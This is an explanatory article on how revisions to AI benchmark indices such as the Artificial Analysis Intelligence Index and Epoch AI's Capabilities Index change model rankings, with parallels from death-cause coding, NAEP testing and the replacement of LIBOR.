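These four stayed in the same order, but the gap between first and last grew from four points to seven. The gap between the two newest models changed more. GPT-6 Astra trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 61 to 66 under version 4.1 and by 55 to 57 under version 4.2, and the two tied at 53 under version 4.3.

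The gap between Fable and Astra narrowed in version 4.2 and closed in version 4.3 for different reasons. Of the tests added in version 4.2, Astra did better on GDP.pdf, scoring 33.2% to Fable's 26.2%, and Fable did better on AA-Briefcase. GDP.pdf has a weight of 10%, so Astra's lead on it narrowed the gap by only 0.7 points. Most of the three-point narrowing must therefore have come from new weights on the older tests, or from changes Artificial Analysis made to their grading. The weights stayed the same in version 4.3, so the tie came from the two replacement tests, apart from any effect of a small change in how GDP.pdf handles images.

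Version 5 affected open models most. These are models whose weights (the model's parameters) anyone can download. The best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that it scored 55 before the revision, three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that under version 5 Opus 5.5 still scored 58 but Kimi fell to 46, which widened the gap to 12 points.

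Moonshot had not yet released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. The best version 5 score among models people could already download was 32. Counting only those models, the gap was 26 points, up from the 12 that kv.by reports from before Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anyone quoting the gap therefore has to say which models count as open.

### Why the open models fell

IT之家 attributes the wider gap largely to private tests, where models lose the points they gained by optimising for public questions. This may explain part of the gap, but the two large differences it highlights are both on public tests. On HLE-Diamond, the new edition of Humanity's Last Exam, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% and Opus 5.5 scored 68%, which accounts for 3.1 of the 12 points. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Kimi scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra had the top score, 63%. Opus 5.5 can't have scored more than that, so this test adds at most 4.4 points. Together,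 the two public tests could explain up to 7.5 points of the gap.

In the published results for FrontierCode 2.0, a private benchmark, open models also did better than the contamination theory would predict. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 25.5%, almost the same as Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%, and the open DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%. Opus 5.5 led the test, so ruling out a large effect requires checking its score.

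Contamination could still have raised Kimi's scores on the tests that Artificial Analysis removed. Artificial Analysis reports that the older Kimi K3 scored 46.9% on Humanity's Last Exam and 26.9% on HLE-Diamond. But HLE-Diamond is a cleaned and updated selection from the same exam, so a model that had memorised the original answers should have kept some of its advantage. The new edition also includes 272 questions with images, which the company had left out of its earlier runs. Comparing scores on the unchanged questions with scores on the new and corrected ones would help separate these effects.

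Harder tasks are a second possible cause. Version 5 spreads out scores even within a single model, widening the gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5's lowest and highest reasoning settings from 20 points to 29. But if the new tests had been harder for every model, Opus 5.5 should have lost points as well.

The choice of tasks is the explanation that best fits the figures. Version 5 dropped the office tasks in GDPval-AA, where Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 20 Elo points behind Opus 5.5, and gave 15% of the weight to scientific work, where Kimi is weak. An index that had kept the office tasks and left out the science would have shown a smaller gap between the two models, even if the same share of the index had been private.

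Kimi K3.1 Pro's best result is harder to interpret. It leads Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67% in Artificial Analysis's run, but in Moonshot's own figures it comes second, with 65.7% to Opus 5.5's 66.4%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, scored 12.6%. Because the tasks are public, Moonshot could have trained the model on similar ones. But its score on Terminal-Bench-Science also rose, from 8.1% to 34%, so at least some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. Testing the model on new, unpublished Terminal-Bench tasks would show how much of the 67% carries over.

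### Timing and conflicts of interest

Versions 4.2 and 4.3 both appeared in September, the month OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and together they erased Fable 5.1's five-point lead. This raised questions about the timing and about an investor in Artificial Analysis who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Artificial Analysis said it had deliberately held back updates during recent launches to keep the index stable, but that the frontier was moving too fast to wait for version 5. When it released version 4.3, it added that each change "stands on its own merits". It did not discuss the investor in either announcement.

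The later results give little evidence that the company was favouring OpenAI. Version 5 halved the weight of GDP.pdf, a test that OpenAI's models led, and put an Anthropic model first. PYMNTS reported that Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to take the lead in November. Still, the version 4.2 announcement included Astra's results, so the company knew how the revision affected the ranking when it published the new version. A maintainer can avoid this suspicion by announcing new tests and weights before it has results for the next major model.

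Bias can also enter more directly, through the grading. In version 5, OpenAI models are the only AI judges on four tests that make up 45% of the index: FrontierCode, AA-Omniscience, HLE-Diamond and GDP.pdf. On AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, the judge compares an answer with a known solution, which leaves little room for favouritism, but FrontierCode's rubric leaves more. Artificial Analysis uses judges from three companies on AA-Briefcase to reduce bias towards related models, and it could do the same on these four tests.

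### Comparing scores across a revision

The first step in reading a new ranking is to find the full version number, the date and the model's reasoning setting, because all three matter. Every model was regraded on the physics test for version 5.0.1, and Opus 5.5's score varies by 23 points between its lowest and highest reasoning settings. Raschka (2026), who maintains an online gallery of language-model designs, records the date of each data pull and shows scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 on separate cards.

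Scores are comparable only within one version of the index. Under version 5, Fable 5.2 scored 65, at least seven points more than Fable 5.1, apart from any small effect of the regrading. Fable 5.1 was already on the list when version 5 came out, and no model scored above 58 then. Fable 5.1's 66 came from an earlier version, so the difference between 66 and 65 is not a decline.

Readers can see what a revision did by comparing the same models under both versions, but this is often impossible for older models. In early November, Raschka found version 5.0 totals for only 15 of the 87 models in the gallery that had a page on the company's site. Globaia, which publishes a chart of AI progress since 2023, switched to the Epoch Capabilities Index for this reason. Artificial Analysis now has a separate Progress Index for comparisons over several years.

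With scores for each test, a reader can also separate the effect of new tests from that of new weights. This is easy for version 4.3 because the weights did not change. Kimi K3 scored 85.0% on the old Terminal-Bench and 12.6% on the new one, which lowered its total by 7.2 points at a weight of 10%. Replacing τ³-Banking (46.0%) with AutomationBench-AA (58.3%) raised its total by 0.6 points, so the net effect of the two replacements was a drop of about 6.6 points.

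When tests and weights change together, the share of the swing attributed to each depends on the order of the calculation. Suppose the maintainer of the invented index also replaces the knowledge test with a harder one, on which Model A scores 40 and Model B scores 50. A goes from four points ahead to nine behind, a swing of 13. If the reader changes the test first and then the weights, the test accounts for 10 points and the weights for three. In the opposite order, the weights account for nine and the test for four. It is best to report both results or their average, which is seven points for the test and six for the weights.

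## Linking old scores to new ones

When models have scores under two versions of an index, comparing the scores shows which models the revision helped and roughly what an old score equals on the new scale. Statisticians call this kind of conversion linking. It depends on the overlap, meaning the models, people or records measured both ways. Health officials and school testers have linked scales for decades, using simpler methods than those now used for AI.

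### Measuring the same cases twice

US officials assign each death an underlying cause from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). In 1999 they moved from the ninth revision, ICD-9, to the tenth, ICD-10. ICD-10 has about 8,000 categories instead of 5,000, and different rules for choosing one cause when a death certificate lists several. A jump in recorded deaths from a given cause that year could therefore come from the new rules rather than a change in people's health.

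Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001) measured these jumps in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*. They took deaths from 1996 already coded under ICD-9 and coded them again under ICD-10. Their sample covered 1,852,671 of the year's 2,314,690 deaths, or 80%. For each cause, they divided the ICD-10 count by the ICD-9 count to get the comparability ratio.

The ratio for pneumonia was 0.6957, so officials attribute about 30% fewer deaths to it under ICD-10 than under ICD-9. Pneumonia often follows from another illness, and ICD-10 lists many more illnesses as its possible cause. If a certificate lists a stroke and pneumonia, officials are now more likely to count the stroke as the cause of death. For Alzheimer's disease the ratio was 1.5536. ICD-9 required a definite diagnosis and put terms such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia" in a separate category, presenile dementia,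 while ICD-10 counts any mention of Alzheimer's. These ratios were preliminary. *Comparability ratio*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives final ratios of 0.6974 for influenza and pneumonia together and 1.5812 for Alzheimer's.

To correct a trend, an analyst multiplies the last figure under the old method by the ratio and compares the result with the first figure under the new method. Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratio Table* does this for septicaemia (blood poisoning), which has a ratio of 1.19. The state's corrected figure for 1998 is 379 deaths, which implies an original count of about 318. The state recorded 376 deaths in 1999. The 18% rise in the raw series almost disappears after the correction.

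Wisconsin's range for the corrected figure, 375.3 to 382.7, is too narrow for judging whether deaths changed, because it covers only the uncertainty in the ratio. The number of deaths in one state also varies by chance, by about 19 in a typical year if the deaths are independent (the square root of 376). The conclusion still holds here because a difference of three deaths is tiny either way, but an analyst who used the narrow range would often mistake chance variation for a real change.

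### When a ratio goes out of date

A ratio describes the cases in the overlap, and later cases may differ, as Anderson and colleagues warn for Alzheimer's disease. Adding the two ICD-9 categories gives a good approximation of the ICD-10 count, so the yearly figures for those categories show how the ratio drifted.

| Year | Alzheimer's disease (ICD-9) | Presenile dementia (ICD-9) | Both | Implied ratio |
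|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 21,397 | 11,877 | 33,274 | 1.56 |
| 1997 | 22,475 | 13,622 | 36,097 | 1.61 |
| 1998 | 22,725 | 15,672 | 38,397 | 1.69 |

Doctors were writing "Alzheimer's-type dementia" more often each year, which raised the second category much faster than the first. Applying the preliminary 1996 ratio to 1998 would therefore give about 35,300 deaths, about 3,100 too few, and create a false jump in 1999. Anderson and colleagues thought the right ratio for 1999 could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9.

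A national ratio may also be wrong for part of the population. CDC advises caution in applying its ratios to specific age, race or sex groups, and Oregon warned against using the national Alzheimer's ratio for deaths in the state. The same problem is worse for AI benchmarks. Changing the harness on ARC-AGI-3, for example, raised some models' scores far more than others'.

A ratio can be close to 1 even when many cases have changed category. Cancer has a preliminary ratio of 1.0068, but many deaths moved into the category from pneumonia while others moved out, for example to HIV. A benchmark revision could similarly reorder the models without changing the average score. Anyone who publishes a link between old and new scores should therefore report the results for each case scored under both versions, as well as the average.

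The choice of overlap sample can also introduce bias. The coding software rejected more than 450,000 of the 1996 records, and staff had coded only 13,703 of these by hand when the preliminary study came out. Rare and complicated deaths were more common among the rejected records, so Anderson and colleagues published no ratio for causes that the sample clearly under-represented. A benchmark maintainer who reruns only strong, recent models on a new version should be just as reluctant to convert the scores of weak, old ones.

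### Comparable groups instead of the same people

Testing the same pupils twice is less reliable than coding the same death certificate twice, because pupils may remember the questions. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US government programme that tracks what pupils know, therefore needed another way to link old scores to new ones when it moved its grade 4 and grade 8 mathematics and reading tests from paper to tablets in 2017.

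The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs the programme, randomly assigned pupils within each school to the paper or tablet version. It then linked the scores in two steps. Most of the 2017 paper questions had also appeared in 2015, so NCES could use them to place the 2017 paper results on the old scale. Because assignment was random, the tablet group should be as able as the paper group. If the paper group averaged 240, the tablet group should too, even if its members answered fewer questions correctly. NCES could therefore adjust the tablet scale until the two averages matched.

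NCES (2018) told Louisiana's school superintendent that roughly 40,000 pupils in the study took the test on paper and 150,000 on tablets for each subject and grade. The paper version was easier. In grade 4, the average share of correct answers was 5.3 percentage points higher on paper in reading and 3.7 points higher in mathematics. In grade 8, the gaps were 1.9 points in reading and 2.9 in mathematics. Without a link between the paper and tablet scores, children would have appeared to get worse at both subjects.

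NCES adjusted the scale so that the national paper and tablet averages would be identical after linking, so their match is not evidence that the link works. The test is whether the same adjustment also fits individual states. NCES made 208 comparisons, covering two subjects and two grades in 52 states and other jurisdictions, and found a statistically significant difference between paper and tablet averages in 21. At the usual 5% level, chance would produce about 10. After NCES corrected for the number of comparisons, only two differences remained significant, and it decided to continue the trend lines.

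That decision was reasonable for the nation but less secure for individual states. Only about 500 pupils in each state took each test on paper, so a real difference of two or three points could easily go undetected. Louisiana's grade 4 reading average was three points lower on tablets than on paper, but the difference was not statistically significant. In eight of the 21 significant cases, the paper results would have shown a different trend for the state, and in seven of those eight the tablet results were more favourable. *The 2017 NAEP Results* (2018), a commentary that called for a full release of the data, also argued that the change of format complicated comparisons between states and with earlier years.

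The method does not always succeed. NCES gave the grade 8 writing test on laptops in 2011 and switched to tablets in 2017. In a comparability study using both devices, pupils on tablets did worse than pupils on laptops in either year. NCES's *2017 Writing* says the study alone could not establish whether the device explained the whole difference or whether pupils' writing had also changed. Grade 4 had no earlier full digital test to link to, only a 2012 pilot. NCES called for more research on both grades rather than publish trends it could not support.

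Linking scores is in one respect easier for AI evaluators than for NCES. A model retains nothing from a test unless its developer trains it on the material, so the same model can take both versions, as with the death certificates. Later NAEP bridge studies also gave some pupils the paper version alongside the digital one. To create a similar overlap, an evaluator must keep the old tasks, harness and grading working, and needs models that are still available to run.

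### Putting many tests on one scale

Linking two tests directly requires models with useful scores on both, but no model has useful scores on both GSM8K, the grade-school arithmetic test, and FrontierMath. Early models would score zero on FrontierMath, and current ones would score near 100% on GSM8K. The two tests can still be linked through a chain of intermediate models and tests.

Epoch AI's ECI does this with item response theory, a family of statistical models that school testers use to compare pupils who sat different exams. The Rasch model, which Stanford's researchers fitted to individual DeepSWE tasks, is the simplest member of the family. The ECI treats a whole benchmark as if it were one question. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

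score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as the ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. When C equals D, the formula predicts a score of 50%. The slope, a, determines how fast the score rises as capability increases.

Solving the formula for C gives the capability that a score s implies: C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / a. Epoch AI's examples include ARC-AGI, with a difficulty (D) of 145.4 and a slope (a) of 0.21. A model that scores 72% on it has a capability of 145.4 + 0.944 / 0.21, or about 150.

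To see how this links tests, suppose two older models with known capabilities of 130 and 140 score 20% and 40% on a new test. Only one curve passes through both points, with a slope of 0.098 and a difficulty of about 144. If a newer model that has never taken the old tests scores 70% on the new one, its capability is about 153.

In practice, Epoch AI estimates every C, D and a at once, looking for the values that best reproduce the whole table of scores. The scores alone can't fix the scale, because the predictions would stay the same if every capability and difficulty were raised by 10, or if they were all doubled and the slopes halved. Epoch AI therefore anchors the scale by holding the capability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and that of GPT-5 at 150. These numbers are as arbitrary as 0 and 100 for the freezing and boiling points of water. In the comments on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities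 Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI's staff said they planned to try to keep these values as they added benchmarks.

Epoch AI adjusts the scores before fitting. Guessing on a question with four options gives 25%, so Epoch AI treats 25% as zero. It also lowers the maximum score when it knows that some questions are faulty. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 40% for the old version of FrontierMath Tier 4, so a raw score of 30% counts as 50%. If a model has scores on both versions, the index uses only the new one. If a model has run at several settings, the index uses its best result on each benchmark, so an ECI score may not describe any single configuration of the model.

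### Why saturated tests make weak links

The formula is most reliable in the middle of a test's range. The table shows the capability that a given score implies on a benchmark of difficulty 145.4, and how much one more percentage point would add to it. The 0.21 slope is from ARC-AGI, and the 0.08 slope is from WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks.

| Score | Implied C, slope 0.21 | One more point adds | Implied C, slope 0.08 | One more point adds |
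|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 145.4 | 0.2 | 145.4 | 0.5 |
| 72% | 149.9 | 0.2 | 157.2 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 155.9 | 0.6 | 172.9 | 1.5 |
| 97% | 162.0 | 2.0 | 188.9 | 5.2 |

A rise from 97% to 98%, which is one more correct answer on a test of 100 questions, therefore adds about two ECI points with the steeper curve and about five with the shallower one. The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so five points is more than four months of progress.

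Chance explains only part of the problem near the ceiling, because scores also vary less there. With 100 independent questions, the standard error of a score is 5 percentage points at 50% and 1.7 at 97%. On the steeper curve, these convert to about 1 and 2.8 ECI points, so the estimate is about three times less precise at 97%, rather than ten times as the table might suggest. Faulty questions are a bigger worry. If the answer key has unnoticed errors on two of the 100 questions, a model that answered every question correctly would score 98%, and the formula would put its capability at 164 however much higher it really was.

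Errors can grow as they pass along the chain. In the invented example, suppose the stronger of the two older models got its value of 140 from a saturated test, and the right value was 142. Correcting it lowers the new test's slope to 0.082 and raises its difficulty to 147. The newer model moves from 153 to 157, so a two-point error at the link produces an error of about four and a half points in the newer model's value.

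Very hard tests have the same weakness at the other end. Ho, Denain and colleagues, who introduced the method behind the ECI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), suspect that the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well enough on them to show where the curve rises.

Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its adjusted scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9. A model that qualifies also keeps its scores outside that range. The rule excludes models whose position would depend entirely on tests that were far too easy or too hard for them. It does not require the tests to be good or to cover different skills.

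A maintainer choosing tests for a long series must also weigh precision against lifespan. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks with steep curves saturate quickly, while those with shallow curves separate models over a wider range. On the two curves above, a model's score rises from 20% to 80% over 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI and 35 points on WeirdML. At a growth rate of 14 points a year, ARC-AGI is informative for about a year and WeirdML for about two and a half. An index needs both kinds of test, and its maintainer has to add new ones before the old ones saturate.

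### From the first fit to the current one

The method has changed since Ho and colleagues published it. The table compares their version with the current one, using Epoch AI's September 2026 counts of models and benchmarks.

| | First fit | Current fit |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 179 | 264 |
| Benchmarks | 38 | 59 |
| Method | regularised least squares | Bayesian |
| What fixes the scale | one benchmark, WinoGrande, with D = 0 and a = 1 | two models, at 130 and 150 |
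| Scores a model needs | any four | four between 0.1 and 0.9 |
| Uncertainty | how far a value can move before the fit worsens by 5% | 90% credible interval |

Least squares finds the set of values that minimises the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. Regularisation adds a penalty for extreme values, so that a model with a few odd results doesn't get an absurd estimate. But the penalty also pulls models with few test results towards the default value, and readers get one number with only a rough idea of how far to trust it.

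The Bayesian version produces a range of plausible values for every parameter. Its prior assumptions about capability and difficulty are so broad that the data almost entirely determine the result. It estimates each benchmark's noise level from the data, so an erratic benchmark should count for less than a consistent one. Epoch AI publishes the average of each AI model's plausible values as its ECI, with an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the method's assumptions are right.

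The first paper's values can be converted to the current scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a raw capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65, a difference of 0.84 that corresponds to 20 ECI points. The table compares some converted scores with those Epoch AI published for September 2026.

| Model | First fit, converted | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 146.7 | 147.1 | +0.4 |
| o3-mini | 141.4 | 141.5 | +0.1 |
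| o1 | 141.2 | 142.7 | +1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 140.7 | 143.0 | +2.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 139.8 | 141.8 | +2.0 |
| o1-mini | 138.3 | 136.6 | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 136.7 | 137.6 | +0.9 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.0 | 126.2 | +1.2 |

For the 15 non-anchor models that Ho and colleagues list, the average change was 0.9 points, and the largest was 2.3, for Claude Opus 4. The conversion is approximate because the paper gives rounded values and lists GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, while Epoch AI first set the GPT-5 anchor at medium effort.

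These changes are small next to the 20-point gap between the anchors, but large enough to reorder models with close scores. In the first fit, o3-mini was ahead of o1, Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by September it was behind all three. The four models had not changed, and their scores were within about a point and a half of each other both times, so neither order deserved much weight.

The comparison can't show what the Bayesian method changed. Epoch AI's September intervals still came from a bootstrap, in which it refitted the index to 500 resampled versions of the data. Most of the movement in the table must therefore come from new scores, new benchmarks and changes in how the data was prepared. No public table seems to compare the same models just before and just after the switch. The code is public, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, so anyone with the data could run both methods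 on the same scores and publish the differences. Maintainers should do this whenever they change a method.

### What happens when a benchmark leaves the index

Dropping a benchmark can change a model's overall score and make it less certain, even though the model has not changed. Suppose a model's results on four equally weighted tests imply capabilities of 148, 150, 151 and 157. Its overall capability is about 151.5 with all four tests and 149.7 without the last. If the tests' errors are independent and equally large, dropping that test also makes the model's uncertainty interval about 15% wider.

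Some models drop out altogether when a test is removed. A model with adjusted scores of 96%, 71%, 55%, 38% and 22% has four in the required range. If Epoch AI removed the test on which it scored 55%, the model would have only three and would drop out. Under the old rule, which counted any four scores, it would have stayed. Older and less popular models are the most likely to drop out, because evaluators tend to concentrate on the leading models. Losing those older and less popular models weakens the link to earlier tests.

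Removing a benchmark can also change the scores of models that were never tested on it. The anchors stay at 130 and 150 by definition, but the raw distance between them, which was 0.84 in the first fit, may change. If dropping a benchmark raised GPT-5's raw capability and made the distance 0.89, each raw unit would be worth fewer ECI points. In the September scores, o3 would then lose about one point and Claude Fable 5, which led with 162.5, would lose about 1.8, even if their own raw values had not changed. The effect grows with distance from the lower anchor, so it is largest for the newest models.

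For the same reason, intervals are narrowest near the anchors. In September, the interval for GPT-5.1, which scored 149.6, was 2.3 points wide, compared with 6.4 for Claude Fable 5 and 9.3 for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The anchors have no interval because all the other intervals describe models' positions relative to them, not because anyone knows the anchors' capability exactly. If frontier models keep moving further from the upper anchor, Epoch AI may eventually need a newer one, and it should then publish a conversion from the old scale.

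Removing benchmarks changes the overall trend less than it changes individual scores. When Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times, the median rate of progress was 0.54 raw units a year, against 0.55 with all of them, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. But maintainers withdraw saturated tests, which connect the old models to the rest, and tests that newer models have memorised, rather than a random selection. A better check would remove the oldest tests together and measure how far the early part of the trend moves.

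This creates a dilemma with a test such as SWE-bench Verified, which the index still included in September, months after OpenAI had advised developers to stop reporting it. Contamination may inflate newer models' scores on the test, but older models' scores help keep old and new results on the same scale. The index could keep only scores from models whose training data ends before the tasks became public or widely copied. For SWE-bench Verified, this would remove many models because the tasks came from code that was already public.

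### How well the index predicts missing scores

A link between tests is useful only if it can predict scores that were not used to fit it. Ho and colleagues checked this with ten-fold cross-validation. They set aside a tenth of the scores, fitted the model to the rest, predicted the held-out scores, and repeated this for each tenth. The predictions accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points.

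That is good for a method that gives each model a single number, and it supports using the index to compare models that took different tests, but it doesn't make the index precise. An error of 10 percentage points on one test corresponds to about two ECI points in the middle of the steeper curve above and about five on the shallower one. Averaging over many tests reduces the error in the index.

In the same check, Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted the scores as well as the S-shaped curve did, accounting for 87% of the variation. With a straight line, going from 97% to 98% is worth no more than going from 50% to 51%. The data therefore can't confirm that the last few points below 100% are worth as much as the S-shaped curve implies, which is another reason not to rely on them.

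Scores hidden at random are also easier to predict than the missing scores that matter most for linking, because a model with one hidden score usually has others on similar tests from the same period. A harder check would be to fit the index only to scores from before a certain date, predict how older models would do on later tests, and then run those models on the later tests to compare.

Ho and colleagues compared their results with one outside measure, METR's estimates of how long a task AI models can complete. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measures and tested it on the others. Their capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Epoch AI has since added METR's time horizons to the benchmarks in its index, so the current index would need some changes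 before it could be tested this way again.

### What one number leaves out

The formula assumes that a model's results depend on one general ability. Where that is wrong, its errors tend to be similar across a developer's models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, in which models work out where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. So if an index replaces a coding test with one based on images, Claude's score is likely to fall and Gemini's to rise, even if the link between the two tests is right on average.

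Unlike Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI does not set explicit weights, but its choice of benchmarks has a similar effect. If a maintainer split one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, the index would in effect count it twice, without any new information. The September list contains both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and separate entries for different tiers of FrontierMath. Including them seems sensible because they differ in difficulty, but they give abstract puzzles and mathematics more influence than one entry for each would.

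Developers might also raise their scores by concentrating on well-known tests. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that major developers had reported with benchmarks that none of them had. Models came out 0.12 raw units, or about three ECI points, higher on the reported ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but the comparison included only 19 benchmarks, so an effect of that size could be real. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper, and some of its researchers co-wrote it. The code and data are public, so others can check whether this affected the results.

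Gaps in the data limit every version of the method. The first fit used 1,324 of 6,802 possible scores, about 19%. Many of the scores come from outside leaderboards and developers, who do not all test models in the same way. Epoch AI itself ran only 13 of the 59 benchmarks included in September. Harness effects, which were so large on ARC-AGI-3, can therefore appear in the index as differences in capability.

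The published intervals do not cover all of this. A credible interval reflects the noise that the statistical model allows for, assuming that one ability, an S-shaped curve and the chosen benchmarks are correct. A different set of tests could move a score outside it. Comparing two AI models by checking whether their intervals overlap can also mislead, because both intervals include shared uncertainty about the scale and the tests, which partly cancels out in a comparison. Epoch AI could make the comparison more accurate by calculating the gap between the two models in each of its simulated sets of values and publishing an interval for that gap.

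One way to account for different skills is to give each model more than one score. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. Other researchers have fitted a version with four abilities, which they identify as fluid intelligence (mainly abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-answering tests. They wanted to include human test-takers, but no single scale could fit both people and models, because most people find the abstract puzzles easy and graduate-level science very hard, while many models show the reverse.

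The four-ability version predicts withheld scores clearly better than a single scale fitted to the same data, but it needs more data than exist. Only about 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. To get a consistent answer, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything, and that each new release in a model family is probably better than the last. The second assumption makes the result less suitable for measuring progress, because it builds some progress into the result. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

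No current frontier model has been tested on the eight benchmarks that most clearly define the ability based on older tests, so the frontier models' positions on that ability come mainly from the assumptions. Running a few new models on those benchmarks would provide real data at little cost, even though the scores would probably be close to the maximum.

### Anthropic's internal version of the index

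Anthropic uses an internal version of the ECI, called AECI, whose scores are not interchangeable with the public ones. OpenAI's o3 scores about 147 on the public index and 149 on Anthropic's. At the recent rate of progress, two points correspond to about seven weeks, which is enough to change a claim about which company was ahead or whether progress had sped up.

Subtracting two points from every AECI value would not be a reliable conversion, because one shared model isn't enough to tell whether the scales differ only by a fixed amount or also in unit size. Claude Fable 5 had a public score of 162.5 in September. If AECI is two points higher throughout, that corresponds to an AECI score of 164.5. If the scales agree at 130 and Anthropic's units are smaller, it corresponds to about 166. A usable conversion would need published scores on both scales for a dozen or more models, from several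 developers and spread over the whole range, with a few held back to test it.

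## Withdrawing a measure that others depend on: cases from finance and official statistics

A link such as Epoch AI's lets people keep comparing models after a test disappears. It doesn't help when a contract, law or public target refers to the old measure and has no rule for what happens once that measure is no longer published. Few AI benchmarks have had much depending on them in this way, but interest rates, country rankings and price indices have.

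### Why regulators gave up on LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow without collateral. Each business day a panel of banks submitted their own rates, and an administrator averaged the middle ones. There were 35 LIBOR rates, one for each combination of five currencies and seven loan lengths. A company might borrow at three-month dollar LIBOR plus two percentage points, so its payments followed the market. *The end of LIBOR* (2024), by the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator that supervised the rate, estimates that contracts worth $400 trillion once referred to it. The dollar rates accounted for about half of that.

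Some banks submitted false rates for LIBOR, especially during the 2008 financial crisis, when a low figure made a bank look healthy. By July 2017 regulators had fined them about $9 billion, according to Financial Times' *FCA* (2017). A new administrator and tighter supervision dealt with much of the misconduct, but they couldn't fix the shortage of trades, because banks had largely stopped the kind of borrowing from each other that LIBOR measured. *The future of LIBOR* (Bailey, 2017), a speech by the FCA's chief executive, describes one LIBOR rate for which about a dozen banks submitted figures every business day. In all of 2016 those banks made only 15 trades of the relevant kind, compared with roughly 3,000 submissions, and they filled the gap with what the industry called expert judgment.

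US regulators had warned in 2013 that banks might leave the panels. Most users ignored the warning, according to the closing report of the Alternative Reference Rates Committee (ARRC, 2023), a group of private firms that the US Federal Reserve convened in 2014 to find a replacement. Users took the risk seriously only when Bailey revealed how hard the FCA had been working to persuade banks to stay.

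### Six years of notice

Before the speech, Bailey asked the 20 panel banks how long an orderly change would take, and most said four or five years. The FCA could not legally force them to contribute for that long, so it negotiated a voluntary agreement for them to continue until the end of 2021. Bailey wanted a set date because in Switzerland, everyone knew that a similar rate would not last, but serious work on its replacement began only after the authorities announced when it would end.

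| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | ARRC chooses SOFR to replace dollar LIBOR |
| July 2017 | Bailey says LIBOR may not survive beyond 2021 |
| April 2018 | The New York Fed starts publishing SOFR |
| March 2021 | The FCA announces final dates for all 35 rates |
| End of 2021 | Most rates in other currencies end, and US banks are due to stop writing new dollar LIBOR contracts |
| March 2022 | Congress passes the LIBOR Act |
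| June 2023 | The last panel, for the dollar, closes |
| September 2024 | The last temporary substitute ends |

The dollar rates had two end dates, one for new contracts and one for old ones. In the 18 months between them, many old contracts matured, so nobody had to convert them. The maintainer of an AI benchmark could do the same by refusing new entries to a leaderboard while still running the test for people already committed to using it.

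### Two rates that measure different things

The Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR) is the cost of borrowing cash overnight with US Treasury securities as collateral. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates it as the volume-weighted median rate of actual transactions, so it needs no expert judgment.

ARRC spent 18 months reviewing candidates before it published a shortlist. It did its own analysis and gave no weight to declarations that a rate met the international standard for benchmarks, because LIBOR's administrator had made the same declaration. It rejected other measures of unsecured bank borrowing because, like LIBOR, they were based on few trades in normal times and fewer in a crisis. OpenAI, by contrast, audited SWE-bench Pro's tasks only after recommending the benchmark.

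SOFR and LIBOR measure different things. Three-month LIBOR was the rate for a three-month loan, known on the first day. SOFR is an overnight rate, so the usual replacement compounds the daily rates over the three months, and the borrower learns the exact figure near the end. LIBOR also included a charge for the risk that a bank would fail, so it rose when banks were in trouble, whereas SOFR includes almost no such charge and typically falls in a crisis.

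This matters most for credit lines, which let a company borrow up to a limit whenever it likes. With LIBOR, borrowing became more expensive when the bank's own costs rose. Cooperman, Duffie and colleagues (2023), in *Bank Funding Risk, Reference Rates, and Credit Supply*, modelled lending tied to SOFR, which lacks that protection. If bank funding costs rose as they did in 2008, companies would draw about 60% more on SOFR lines than on LIBOR lines. Banks would anticipate this and offer about 6% less credit, at an expected cost about 0.15 percentage points higher.

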